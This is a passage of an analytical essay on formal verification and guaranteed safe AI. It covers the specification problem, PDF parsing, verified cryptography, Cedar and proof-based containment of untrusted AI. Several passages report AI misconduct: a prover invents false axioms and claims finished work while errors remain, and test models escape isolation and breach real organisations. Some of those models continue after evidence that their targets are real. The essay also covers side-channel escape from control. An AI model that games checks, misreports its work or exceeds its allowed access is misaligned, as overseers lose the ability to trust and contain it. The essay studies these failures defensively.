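The difficulty returns when somebody tries to prove the statement. A proof that the car hits nobody needs a premise about the pedestrian detector, perhaps that it almost never misses a person less than 30 metres away. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they describe as "compositional verification without compositional specifications", and point to methods that automatically infer what each part must guarantee to the others. Such methods can work out how good the detector has to be, but somebody still has to find out whether it is that good with real people in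 front of real cameras.

The argument also depends on the kind of harm. A collision is a physical event, so it is easier to describe when looking at the whole car. For an AI assistant, the whole system includes the people who use it, which brings more psychology into the specification and probably makes it harder to write. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked how anyone would construct a specification that AIs won't exploit human psychology.

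### AI as a writer of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues expect progress in AI to make good specifications easier to create. AI systems could suggest specifications, criticise the ones people propose, and find cases where two candidates differ. Finding such cases looks especially promising because it draws on the same abilities as proving. For example, one version of the sorting program's second condition might require every item in each list to occur somewhere in the other, while another requires a permutation. An AI that tries and fails to prove them equivalent can report that turning 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 satisfies only the first. A person who has never read a formal specification can see at once that 1, 3 is the wrong result.

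This method depends on the candidates containing different mistakes. If two specifications for the hospital's program both wrongly sort urgency scores in ascending order, they agree on every case, and comparing them won't reveal the error. To catch the mistake, a critic, human or machine, would need to know that a score of 5 means a patient who can't wait. Experiments are needed to establish how well current AI systems do this sort of work.

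Dalrymple and colleagues also describe how proving could improve autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary text into a formal language. One AI model translates statements from mathematical papers, and another tries to prove the translations. If a translated theorem can be proved, and it helps to prove other theorems as the original does, the translation is probably right and can be used for training. This works because a mathematical theorem is connected to many others, and a bad translation tends to break some of those connections. A hospital's requirements have few such connections. The wrong sorting order was as provable as the right one would have been, and no other theorem depended on it.

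Making the AI safe also conflicts with making it useful for this purpose. To limit the danger from a powerful prover, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training it only on mathematics and computer science, so that it never learns much about the outside world. Such an AI could be an excellent prover, but it would know almost nothing about elderly people or their homes, so it would be a poor adviser on what harms an elderly man at home.

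An AI with that knowledge is harder to trust. Omohundro's plan is to give an untrusted AI a precisely specified task and accept its answer only with a proof. But a proof checker can't detect that a specification leaves out something people care about. People would therefore have to review any specification an untrusted AI writes, even though they can freely use an untrusted AI as a prover. This review becomes more important as the AI gets better at hiding omissions. Level 5 includes it, since people audit every part, so specifications would be produced only as fast as people could audit them.

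### A difficulty that rivals share

Dalrymple and colleagues end their discussion of specifications by arguing that most approaches to AI safety, not only theirs, need a formal specification or at least a formal account of what the AI should optimise. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly argues that every strategy relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit.

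This argument has some force as a defence of the programme against its competitors. If a company trains an assistant to earn high ratings from people, the ratings stand in for a specification, and the assistant may learn to please the raters instead of helping them. It would be inconsistent to reject guaranteed safe AI for its imperfect specifications and then rely on an unexamined one. An explicit specification is also easier to criticise, because outsiders can read it and point out what it omits.

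But none of this shows that anyone can write the specifications. Every method may face the same shortage, so that f in the earlier arithmetic is low for all of them. That gives no reason to expect f to rise.

Guaranteed safe AI also has a larger specification problem than other approaches, because its guarantees depend on a formal statement of what is to be proved. Other approaches often work at levels 1 and 2, where people only have to recognise bad behaviour when they see it. A reviewer may notice that an assistant is manipulating somebody without being able to define manipulation. Reviewers miss things and disagree, and Dalrymple and colleagues are right that human review can't produce a strong guarantee. But it produces some evidence about properties that have no formal statement, which a prover can't address at all.

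### Omohundro's forecast

In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to match a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026. He believed this would lead to many applications in safety and elsewhere. The experts' prediction has come true. The Lean-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI announced in September 2026 goes well beyond what anyone expects of a PhD student, even if it turns out not to answer the prize question. AI has also proved every VeriContest theorem. Weaker results on operating-system proofs in early 2026 suggest that this ability was still uneven, but they do little to change the conclusion.

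The many safety applications that this view predicts haven't appeared. There are useful beginnings, such as the compression library and the hardware-design project, and a few companies verify code for customers, but most of the new specifications belong to benchmarks. If the second half of the prediction had come true, login systems, power-grid controllers and AI chips would routinely come with proofs by now.

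A delay of some months is weak evidence against the forecast, since companies take years to replace their equipment. Omohundro also didn't think better provers would be enough on their own. He expected society to keep its insecure power grids, phone systems and voting machines until some big event forced a change, and he wanted researchers to have detailed plans ready for that moment. If so, people could know how to write the simple specifications and still not write them for lack of customers. Cheaper proofs would not solve this if something other than price is holding those customers back.

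ARIA, the British research agency, has made a similar bet on timing in funding Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple wrote the founding thesis of the programme, which aims for measurable limits on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. By early 2025 ARIA was funding many projects that could test the approach, but there was no compelling demonstration yet. Several of the researchers wanted to settle the concepts first, and were counting on progress in autoformalization and AI-assisted programming to help later with both the specifications and the proofs.

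The Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit that Tegmark works with, has so far contributed most visibly to proving. Its vericoding benchmark, which Tegmark co-authored, tests the two steps that he and Omohundro had called really hard.

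## The view that proving was never the main obstacle

Several people with long experience of formal methods think the hard part of verified software is deciding what the code should do, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro thought it was writing the code and proving it correct. If the first view is right, a shortage of statements worth proving will soon limit the use of cheap automated provers.

### Two older versions of the argument

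On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up its own signals bouncing off the rising moon. The people who met to assess the report doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York that day, and nobody launched missiles in response. Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

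Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox and Stanford, argued that designers begin with a simplified model of the part of the world that interests them. They write both the program and the specification in terms of that model, and a proof shows only that the two agree. If the model leaves out the moon, the specification will too, and the proof will still succeed. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulation doesn't help either, because it runs on the same model.

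He also showed how hard it is to write down even a simple intention. If a program must split a number C into two factors, and the specification says only that A × B = C, the program can return 1 and 14 when given 14. If the designer forbids 1, it can return −1 and −14. A contract for a refrigerator is even harder to write. It can specify the temperature, power consumption and volume, but the buyer also assumes that the refrigerator won't weigh more than a ton or throw things across the kitchen when somebody opens the door. A proof checker can't fill in such assumptions from common sense as people do.

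Smith saw the difficulty of proving as a problem, but he thought the gap between model and world was more serious. In 1985 people could verify programs of up to several hundred lines, while the American missile defence system then under discussion needed an estimated ten million. People and AI can now verify much larger programs, but that wouldn't add the moon to a model that had left it out.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives a good reply. Physicists have proved theorems about simplified models since Newton, and the theorems are useful because people can test the predictions against the world. But this works best where a wrong prediction does little harm. Smith, for example, hoped that nobody would ever get to test a missile defence system in a real war.

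*Specification* (2016), by Kristin Yvonne Rozier, then at Iowa State University, gives figures for human and computer time in two studies of an automated air traffic control system. The studies used model checking, in which software searches every state that a design can reach and either confirms a requirement or reports a case that breaks it. Nobody has to write a proof, so the studies give an early idea of what happens when proving takes almost no human work. In the first, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the computer checked them in less than 10. The follow-up took over 1,000 hours of preparation for 1,620 checks, which averaged about five minutes each and took about 135 hours in total. Even if an hour of computing cost as much as an hour of an expert's time, free checking would have cut the combined cost of either study by only about a tenth.

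These figures somewhat overstate the time that specifications take, because they include work on a formal model of the design, and Rozier doesn't separate those hours from the hours spent on requirements. The checks also covered designs rather than finished code, which usually takes much more proving. But her account of the requirements also supports the view that proving wasn't the main obstacle. Teams at NASA designed some critical systems without any formal requirements, and others wrote them only when testing began. Where requirements existed early, a single sentence could mix how the system works, how it ought to behave and why it complies with the rules.

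Software can detect some bad specifications by checking whether two requirements contradict each other and whether a requirement holds only because its condition never arises. For example, "if the cabin loses pressure, the alarm sounds" is true of any design whose model can't represent a loss of pressure. The hospital's requirement to put the least urgent patients first would pass both checks, though, because it is consistent and its condition arises every day.

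### Difficult or merely expensive

Mike Dodds of Galois makes the fullest case for this view in *Specifications Don't Exist*, based on a talk he gave in late 2024. He imagines aliens who will spare humanity if it produces a verified version of GCC within a year. GCC is a widely used compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions for the machine. Dodds thinks warehouses full of mathematicians could do this for less than about $2.2 billion, because researchers have already built one verified compiler, CompCert, and basically know how. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, the money might not help, because nobody can define formally what a browser is.

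So verifying the compiler is expensive, and verifying the browser is difficult. Dodds's hypothesis is that verification is only ever expensive once somebody has a good specification. He lists five traits that the most useful specifications tend to share:

- People can write them using fairly simple mathematics.
- They are easy to reason about, so that people can use them to understand the system.
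- They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it.
- The system's designers and users broadly agree on them.
- They change little when the system changes.

A compiler does well on all five. It translates one program into another, everybody agrees that the second should do what the first specifies, and this requirement stays the same when engineers make the compiler faster. A browser's boundary is less clean because it interacts with web pages, users, extensions and other programs. Advertisers and readers want different things from it, and its makers keep adding features. Dodds groups cryptographic libraries, microkernels (small operating-system cores such as seL4) and parsers (programs that read structured files) with compilers. He considers such systems a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

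Outside the niche, his clients have plenty of informal specifications, and these conflict. One client may offer two slides and another a 7,000-page requirements document. When his team finds that a system departs from such a document, the client often answers that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. When the team tries to write a formal specification with the client, it has to ask how the system is allowed to behave in some unusual situation, and the client has never thought about it.

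This is a deeper problem than mistranslation. The hospital's staff already knew that urgent patients go first, so any of them could have corrected the sorting order. But they may never have decided whether a patient who scores 4 and has waited five hours should go before one who scores 5 and has just arrived. A formal specification has to choose an answer or deliberately allow both, and until the staff decide, neither version faithfully records what they want.

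Dodds predicts that once proofs are cheap, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. As he puts it, "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." His prediction can't be tested yet, because cheap proofs are still mostly limited to small programs. Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro, Dodds expects verified software to spread rapidly through a short list of components and then slow down, even as provers keep improving.

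### The attempt to formalise PDF

Dodds's main evidence comes from PDF, the common document format. It looks like an easy case, since it has an official standard, a huge number of example files and roughly 60 viewers. Attackers hide malicious content in PDF files, so DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded a programme called SafeDocs to make such files safer to open. According to the PDF Association, the industry body that coordinates the standard, the programme was based on the idea that software should treat all valid input as a formal language. A program can then reject any input outside that language, provided someone has defined it.

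According to Galois' *Building DaeDaLus and ICARUS*, the usual tools for defining formal languages work well for simple formats but can't describe an industrial one like PDF. One part of a file may determine how to read a later part, for instance by giving the number of items that follow. Galois therefore built a new language, DaeDaLus, and worked with the PDF Association to define PDF in it. Software translates DaeDaLus definitions into parsers. Galois also built a workbench that runs many existing readers on a large collection of files and groups the files by the results.

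The work soon exposed faults in the standard. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes one that dated from the first version in 1993. A PDF can contain small images whose properties have both full and abbreviated names, so a file may give an image's width under "Width" or "W". The standard, which runs to 1,000 pages of English, didn't define what a viewer should do if a file gave both with different values. The engineers noticed the problem when they tried to simplify their formal definition by merging the two kinds of name. Galois then made a test file with eight images, most of them with such conflicts, and six prominent viewers displayed it in very different ways. The PDF Association's technical group discussed several repairs and decided that the abbreviation takes precedence.

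A committee could settle that question because it was narrow and almost any answer would do. Most of the remaining trouble comes from files that break the standard but open anyway. People are likely to blame the viewer when a document doesn't open, so viewers repair as many faulty files as they can, each in its own way. Anantharaman (2023) reports that PDF parsers often deviate from the specification and fail on entirely different sets of files. Dodds found that some files in a large collection conformed closely to the standard and some contained known attacks, but most fell into neither group, and nobody could say whether those were good or bad.

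After several years, Galois had a formal specification that Dodds calls neither descriptive nor normative. It didn't describe existing viewers, and no single definition could describe them all, because they disagree about the same file. It also didn't set out what his team thought viewers should do. A rule that only files conforming to the standard are valid would be easy to state, but a viewer that followed it would reject documents people open every day. Dodds saw no clear route to a more rigorous specification that everybody would accept.

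The project's results were better than his verdict suggests. Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues (2024) report in *Daedalus* that they used the language to build a reference implementation of PDF with the PDF Association. A team of testers then attacked it along with several other PDF parsers, and it was the only one in which they found no defects. This is the developers' own report, and surviving an attack is much weaker evidence than a proof. But although the specification did not define PDF, it still produced the safest parser in the test, which may be enough for somebody who mainly wants to open a stranger's file without letting an attacker in.

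### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds comes to a similar conclusion from software testing. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which gave his personal views, he distinguished four levels. Properties are what should always or never be true, a specification describes what the system does, an implementation does it, and reality is what people ultimately care about. He sees a substantial difficulty between each level and the next.

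For the robot that helps an elderly man at home, the property is that its arm never hurts him. The specification limits the arm to 20 centimetres per second, the implementation is the control program, and reality includes a worn motor and a man who leans forward without warning. A proof can show that the program never commands a higher speed, but not that this speed is harmless or that the motor will stay within it. The world-spec gap in this example therefore consists of two gaps, one between the property and the specification and the other between the implementation and reality.

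Hatfield-Dodds has maintained Hypothesis, a testing library that he says about a million developers use. A developer writes a property, such as that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, and the library runs the implementation on many random inputs to look for a counterexample. This gives no guarantee that the property always holds, but the developer needs only one property rather than a full specification.

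He mainly criticises the plan of Dalrymple and colleagues to prove an AI safe according to a world model and a safety specification. He objects that this only shifts the problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because somebody now has to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the harms that worry people and asking why each would or wouldn't happen. For the robot, the list might include spilled tea, a fall and a stranger giving it orders, each with evidence that something prevents it.

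Moving the problem into an explicit world model at least lets outsiders criticise it. Threat modelling also depends on somebody's picture of the world, and a list of threats that omits the moon is no better than a formal model that omits it. But people can add a threat to a list in a minute, in ordinary language, whereas a formal model needs a mathematical description of everything the threat involves. Easier proving doesn't change this comparison much, since it doesn't make the world model any easier to build.

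The objection is most convincing for ambitious specifications. Hatfield-Dodds reads Tegmark and Omohundro as proposing that DNA synthesis machines should have to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a machine that refuses to make certain pathogens. That specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and a prover could check that the machine never makes anything on the list. But the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. Verifying that all the DNA it makes is safe would require the missing biology, which a better prover can't supply.

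He supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software could replace capable AI. He expects hand-written programs to perform worse than learned systems where machine learning works best, so people will keep using learned systems and will have to deal with their risks. He also thinks that AI sold as a mere tool won't remain one, because somebody will turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next and sending the answers to the robot. This argument applies to tools that can answer general questions. A verified compression library can't choose a robot's actions, so the argument gives no reason to avoid narrow verified tools, and he doesn't claim that it does.

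### Whether "never" is true

The claim that proving was never the main obstacle is historically wrong, and Dodds concedes as much. He writes that the cost of proof has dominated formal verification so far, because people couldn't afford to verify even systems with simple specifications. The 20 person-years spent on seL4 support him. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, counts both finding the right specification and proving it among the hard parts. His example is Microsoft's IronFleet project, which used advanced automatic solvers and still took 3.7 person-years to produce 5,000 lines of verified code, about four lines a day. At that speed, hardly any company would have got far enough to find out how scarce its specifications were.

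Proofs took a lot of work, and it was hard to predict how much. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Dodds recalls verifying part of a cryptographic library for Amazon. His team first proved the main theorems for a fixed set of key sizes, then for keys of any size. The two statements looked extremely similar, but the second proof took nearly as much work as the first. AI would probably greatly reduce this kind of work, since the specification changed little and most of the effort went into the proof.

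The same essay suggests that what many companies lack most is a reason to want proofs or specifications. One maker of high-assurance systems saw no benefit in a tool that would make its product more correct, because it neither won nor lost sales on reliability. It did want to spare its engineers from writing by hand the millions of tests needed to comply with regulations. Clients also dislike paying for months of definitions and partial results before they get a theorem they can use. Cheap automated proving should shorten that wait, but it won't make a company want proofs if its buyers don't reward correctness. A client who can't read the theorem will also still have to trust someone else's account of it. Dodds has found that such accounts tend to lose their caveats as they pass from engineers to executives to the press office, which may end up claiming that the system has no bugs.

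Dodds's view is more plausible about the future, although a footnote in *Specifications Don't Exist* weakens it. He writes there that compilers and microkernels are easy to specify only with today's tools, which took half a century to develop. Whether a system is "naturally" specifiable therefore depends partly on the tools available. A computer scientist in 1970 might have thought an operating-system kernel as hard to specify as Dodds thinks the browser is. This doesn't make the browser easy to specify, but it suggests that the list of specifiable systems can grow, and it counts against his stronger suggestion that no precise and coherent specification can exist for most systems.

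PDF is also unusual in some ways. Dozens of competing viewers must handle decades of other people's files, and each gains users by being lenient. A hospital's internal records system has only one implementation, so its owner can decide that it should reject malformed records. Like Dodds's other clients, though, the hospital still has undecided questions, such as how to rank a long wait against a higher score. PDF is good evidence about formats and protocols that many companies implement, which are common and often matter for security. The conversations with clients are better evidence about ordinary software, but they come from one consultant's recollections, and nobody has counted how often they end in a usable specification.

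### Partial and published specifications

The most practical reply to Dodds is that nobody needs a full specification of a browser to prove something useful about one. Wayne points out that even when developers don't know exactly what customers want, they know customers don't want crashes or security holes. Developers can prove that a sorting function always finishes and never writes outside its memory without specifying that it sorts. As Dodds notes, the programming language Rust already does something similar on a large scale. Its compiler checks every safe program for memory errors without requiring programmers to write a specification.

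Rozier found comparable statements for aircraft. A laser altimeter shouldn't report a height above its operating ceiling, three altimeters should roughly agree, and a sensor that shows the aircraft falling faster than gravity allows must be faulty. These statements don't define safe flight, but engineers can take them from a manual or a physics textbook and reuse them on many aircraft. A monitor can also check them during flight, against the real world rather than a model of it. Comparing the radar's readings with another sensor's might have caught the 1960 moonrise error, if someone had thought to install a second sensor.

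Dodds accepts much of this reply. He regards a test case as a small partial specification, popular because it is useful immediately and doesn't require the team to settle everything else. He would like specification tools to have the same advantages, and he hopes careful design can make specifications easier to write, as it did for programs, which hundreds of millions of people can now write. He objects to demanding one complete and coherent description of a system that never had one. However, partial specifications leave most of a system's purpose uncovered. For example, a browser that never corrupts memory can still send a user's password to the wrong website.

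A different reply is that standards bodies can settle questions on which everyone else disagrees. The PDF Association publishes the Arlington PDF Model, a free machine-readable description of every kind of object that a PDF can contain. During SafeDocs, researchers compared the model with a large collection of real files. According to the PDF Association, this led to several changes in the official standard, some of which brought it into line with what viewers already did. In November 2022 the association announced $1.3 million from DARPA for another year of work on redesigning the specification around unambiguous machine-readable parts. The definition that Dodds found neither descriptive nor normative was therefore part of a process that gradually moved the official text towards practice.

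This process is slow, and it depends on an organisation that viewer makers will listen to. It also works better for structure than for meaning. A model of PDF objects can define which entries an image may have, but it doesn't indicate whether a document is an invoice or a fraud. Chip design shows how far an industry can take formal specification when mistakes are expensive enough. Michael, Drusinsky and Wijesekera (2021), in *Formal Verification of Cyberphysical Systems*, recall that Intel took a charge of $475 million to replace faulty processors, and report that by 2021 formal specification was an integral part of the standard for SystemVerilog, a language engineers use to design and check chips. The standard gives designers a common way to write specifications, but they still have to decide what each chip should do.

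## The view that cheap proofs should be spent on what can be specified

Some people would start using cheap proofs right away on the components that Dodds considers easy to specify, such as cryptographic libraries and parsers. They don't expect this alone to make AI safe, but it could remove some of the ways a human or AI attacker can do damage.

### Common ground with optimists and sceptics

Quinn Dougherty accepts most of the sceptics' case. Dougherty doesn't want to write human values into a specification, because an AI that searched hard for ways to satisfy it would find some that nobody intended. Dougherty also regards proofs about neural networks as a dead end, and agrees with Dodds that most systems have no specification. Dougherty would begin with pure functions, which compute an output from an input without any other effect, such as sending an email. A compression routine can be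 a pure function. Dougherty shares the optimists' forecast that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes too dangerous to contain, which would give people some time to use the proofs to protect themselves.

Kleppmann is closer to the optimists. He argues that verified software is rare because, for most systems, the proofs would cost more than the bugs they prevent. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs. Suppose a bug would cost a developer $10,000 and the users $1 million. The developer has no financial reason to pay $100,000 for a proof that prevents it, but would pay $5,000. Kleppmann also expects AI-written code to increase the demand for proofs, since he would rather have a proof that such code is correct than have people review it. He agrees with the sceptics that the difficulty will then move to the specification. AI could translate between formal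 and ordinary language, and he considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, applies a similar idea to the oversight of AI. Language models write faster than people can read, so people skim the text and trust it. If a model delivers a long argument as a Lean proof, a person has to check only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, as with the Riemann proof. Miranda warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, presumably because people stop looking for the mistake.

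Miranda is more hopeful than Dougherty about how much people can formalize, and sees no reason in principle to exclude even love. But like Dodds, Miranda doubts that people can let a machine decide what they want. The method saves a great deal of reading when the AI's output is a theorem, but much less when it is advice about a medical treatment, because nobody has formally stated what makes such advice good.

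### How a proof removes a class of attack

Suppose a company's servers have to read messages from strangers. The proposed path would go roughly like this:

1. An engineer picks a component that attackers can reach and whose job people can state, here the parser that reads incoming messages.
2. The engineer specifies what a valid message looks like. The parser must accept every valid message, reject everything else and never touch memory outside the message.
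3. An AI writes the parser and a proof, or only the proof if the company keeps its old parser.
4. A proof checker accepts the proof, and other software confirms that the AI hasn't changed the specification or added assumptions.
5. The company installs the parser. Malformed messages can no longer corrupt its memory, and this includes kinds of malformed message that nobody has thought of yet.

The company still needs other defences. A valid message can contain a fraudulent order. Attackers can also use side channels, which are leaks through effects such as the time a computation takes or the power it uses. A specification of inputs and outputs normally doesn't cover side channels.

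### Cryptographic libraries verified by AI

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, August 2026) describes the verification of Curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that the messaging app Signal uses. People supplied a trusted library of mathematical facts and the contracts (preconditions and postconditions) for the functions that other programs call. The team's system, CryptoProver, used the model Claude Fable 5 to write all the specifications and proofs between the two. After 11.4 hours and $466.99 of AI use, the verifier Verus accepted the whole library. The original developers had reported that verifying it took three people five months.

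That comparison favours the AI, because its run began with the contracts, the trusted library and the order of the proofs already in place. But it still shows that people don't have to write every specification. Only the outermost specifications and the trusted facts needed human care. The AI could write the internal specifications without putting the final claim at risk, because one that is too weak won't be enough to prove the contract above it.

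An earlier attempt shows why somebody has to check for added assumptions. The AI reported that it had proved 97.1% of what was required. A manual audit then found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the AI had invented, which Verus accepts without proof. Ten of these axioms were false, including one which implied that any string of bytes was the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Another five proofs had broken other parts of the library. The prompt had forbidden both kinds of fault, but no software enforced this. The AI never changed the specification in 451 rounds of work, which the prompt also forbade and software did prevent.

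Sun and colleagues then had software enforce the other two bans, and their finished system applies eight such checks. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45, so it had already been capable of real proofs. When they ran the model on the later task without CryptoProver, the run cost $1,117 and the model claimed to have finished while seven errors remained.

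They also verified chacha20, an encryption library that nobody had verified before. People wrote a formal version of the public standard, and Claude Opus 4.8 proved in 15 minutes, for $4.14, that the existing code met it. This proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors. Neither library's proof covers side channels or shows that the encryption method itself is hard to break.

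*ShannonProver* (2026) reports that AI agents can do a substantial part of the machine-checked proofs that cryptographers write. Experts often discover the definitions they need only while writing such a proof, when their existing definitions make a statement hard to prove. Specifying and proving are therefore partly the same work in this field, and cheaper automated proving could speed up both.

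### Project Everest

Before AI could do this work, the largest attempt to verify internet security software was Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. The project aimed to replace the software behind HTTPS, which protects web traffic. About 25 researchers and engineers signed up at the start, for a planned five years. The June 2026 retrospective *Project Everest*, by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports about 1.3 million lines of source text in the project's language, F*. Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python now use some of the project's cryptographic code.

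The team never attempted the HTTPS protocol itself, though, and they didn't finish the proof for the "handshake", in which two computers agree on secret keys. Ahman and colleagues recall that this proof required knowledge of the standard, the low-level code, the proof language and the cryptography, and that nobody on the team was an expert in all four. An AI system with some competence in each could probably have helped a lot.

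Their parsers did better than they had expected. Since 2021, verified parsers have checked the headers of every message that enters or leaves the virtual network of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. About 5,000 lines of specification generate 30,000 lines of C code, which has run for five years without incident.

Many of these message formats had no specification. Engineers had to recover the specifications by reading and testing the old code, which Ahman and colleagues call "specification archaeology". Unlike Galois with PDF, they could start from one existing component instead of dozens of viewers that disagreed. Before Microsoft would install the parsers, the team also had to prove that a parser never reads the same part of a message twice, since an attacker might change the message between reads. Parsers are among the easiest components to specify, yet the experts still needed the product's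 engineers to help them work out what to prove.

### Cedar

Cedar is a language in which developers write rules about who may do what. One rule might let people edit any list they own, while another forbids interns from creating lists. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2024), says that Cedar powers two of its products, Amazon Verified Permissions and AWS Verified Access.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, wrote a simple working model of the Cedar authorization language in Lean and proved seven properties of it. One is that the model denies a request if any "forbid" rule applies or no "permit" rule does. The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714. The product is a separate Rust program of 15,693 lines. The team tests it against the model on millions of random inputs every day, but did not prove that the two match. Any difference in their outputs reveals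 a mistake in one of them.

Trying to write the proofs uncovered four bugs, and testing uncovered another 21. Ten of those 21 came from comparison with the Lean model, and eight came from tests of how Cedar reads and prints rules, which the model leaves out. According to a talk on Cedar from luxas.dev, these methods missed nine other bugs. A good part of the benefit thus came from testing against a specification, without any proof about the Rust code.

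Disselkoen and colleagues chose testing because in 2024 they considered the tools for proving Rust code, including Verus, inadequate. The Curve25519-dalek result suggests this judgement may now be out of date, at least for self-contained code. If so, cheap proving could close a gap between specification and implementation that Amazon has so far only narrowed.

For another authorization engine, Amazon's engineers did prove the code itself. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* reports that they wrote a new engine in Dafny and translated it into Java. They still compared it with about a quadrillion samples from real use, because they had to make sure that the specification matched the service's actual behavior, which no proof could have shown.

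Customers also write their own rules, and a correct engine will still enforce a rule that mistakenly lets interns delete everything. Cedar's developers have therefore built tools that analyse the rules. One tool can prove that two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests, which helps customers tidy up old rules without changing anyone's access. *SymCert* describes how to verify such tools in Lean, but even with a verified tool, the customer has to know who should have access.

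### Proof as one layer of defence

Dougherty compares layers of security to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. A proof can make one slice nearly solid, but attackers can still use side channels, errors in the specification and anything unverified. Omohundro told Dougherty that he would rather try to close the world-spec gap than rely fully on layers. Dougherty's position is easier to defend because it doesn't require anyone to describe the world completely.

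One objection is that attackers will move to the unverified parts. How much this matters depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose an attacker has ten separate ways into a system, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 65%, and closing one of them reduces it only to 61%. Suppose instead that the attacker has to get through three barriers in a row, with a 50% chance at each. The attack then succeeds 12.5% of the time, but if a proof cuts the chance at one barrier to 1%, it succeeds only 0.25% of the time.

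These figures assume that the chances are independent, which is optimistic when the same capable AI attacks every part. Still, they are a reason to use proofs first at points that every attack has to pass. In one trial, attackers used rogue camera software and an infected USB stick to reach the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter in flight. They damaged some subsystems but couldn't affect the helicopter's safe operation, because the design relied on a verified kernel to keep the parts separate.

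Dougherty suggests a similar point of control for AI. The AI would work inside a closed environment and could affect the outside world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets the overseers' specification. Dougherty thinks an arbitrarily capable AI could probably still escape through side channels, but expects the arrangement to be useful before AI becomes that capable.

The plan does not combine well with Dougherty's advice to start with pure functions. An AI that may release only pure functions could supply a sorting routine, but it couldn't run a server, which requires changing files and sending messages. Dougherty thinks proofs about such effects are a long way off. For now, AI agents confined to the closed environment would lose much of their usefulness.

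### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company tested its models' hacking skills in July. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

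The isolation failure at OpenAI violated properties that engineers know how to state for a given network, such as "no program in the test environment can exchange data with the internet" and "no test agent can read another system's passwords." A verified engine like Cedar could help to enforce the second. But the models exploited weaknesses in infrastructure that the test shared with other work. A proof about one gateway would not have covered the services next to it, and verifying all of them could have been a very large project.

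bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the incidents on a "configuration error" that gave the models internet access. Verified isolation software would not have prevented the breaches by itself, because it would have enforced the wrong settings. But a rule against internet access was easy to specify, and software could have checked the settings against it before each test. Outside suppliers provided the test environments, which probably made it less clear who should do that checking.

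Checking the settings would also have been more reliable than watching the models. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

The remaining failures were matters of judgement. Anthropic's models had been told during the tests that they were in a simulation without internet access. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models involved behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. "Stop if the target turns out to be real" is a sensible instruction, but following it requires weighing evidence, and nobody has formally specified how to do that well.

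OpenAI staff noticed models reaching the internet in late May, and after a second alert in June, on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A proof couldn't have made that judgement, but they could have decided in advance that any contact with the internet would stop the test automatically, and a prover could have checked that the shutdown program followed this rule. Staff would then have had to accept some interruptions from false alarms.

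### Security and alignment

A harder objection is that all this improves computer security in general without making any AI better behaved. OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A stronger barrier would have contained those agents, but they would still have tried to get past it.

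Dougherty accepts that secure infrastructure is good for everybody whether or not AI is dangerous. But the prospect of AI much more capable than human hackers could justify far more protection than companies would otherwise buy. For example, a model that had copied itself out of a laboratory might find it harder to seize control if the electricity grid were very well protected. One researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI told Dougherty that their plan for survival depends heavily on SSH, a standard program for logging in to remote computers.

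This reply is convincing for AI that does harm by breaking into computers. It is much weaker for an assistant that harms people through what it tells them, because the barrier has to let the assistant's words through and nobody can specify which words are harmless. Verified infrastructure mainly gives people more time to notice bad behaviour and correct it by other means.

### Slow adoption

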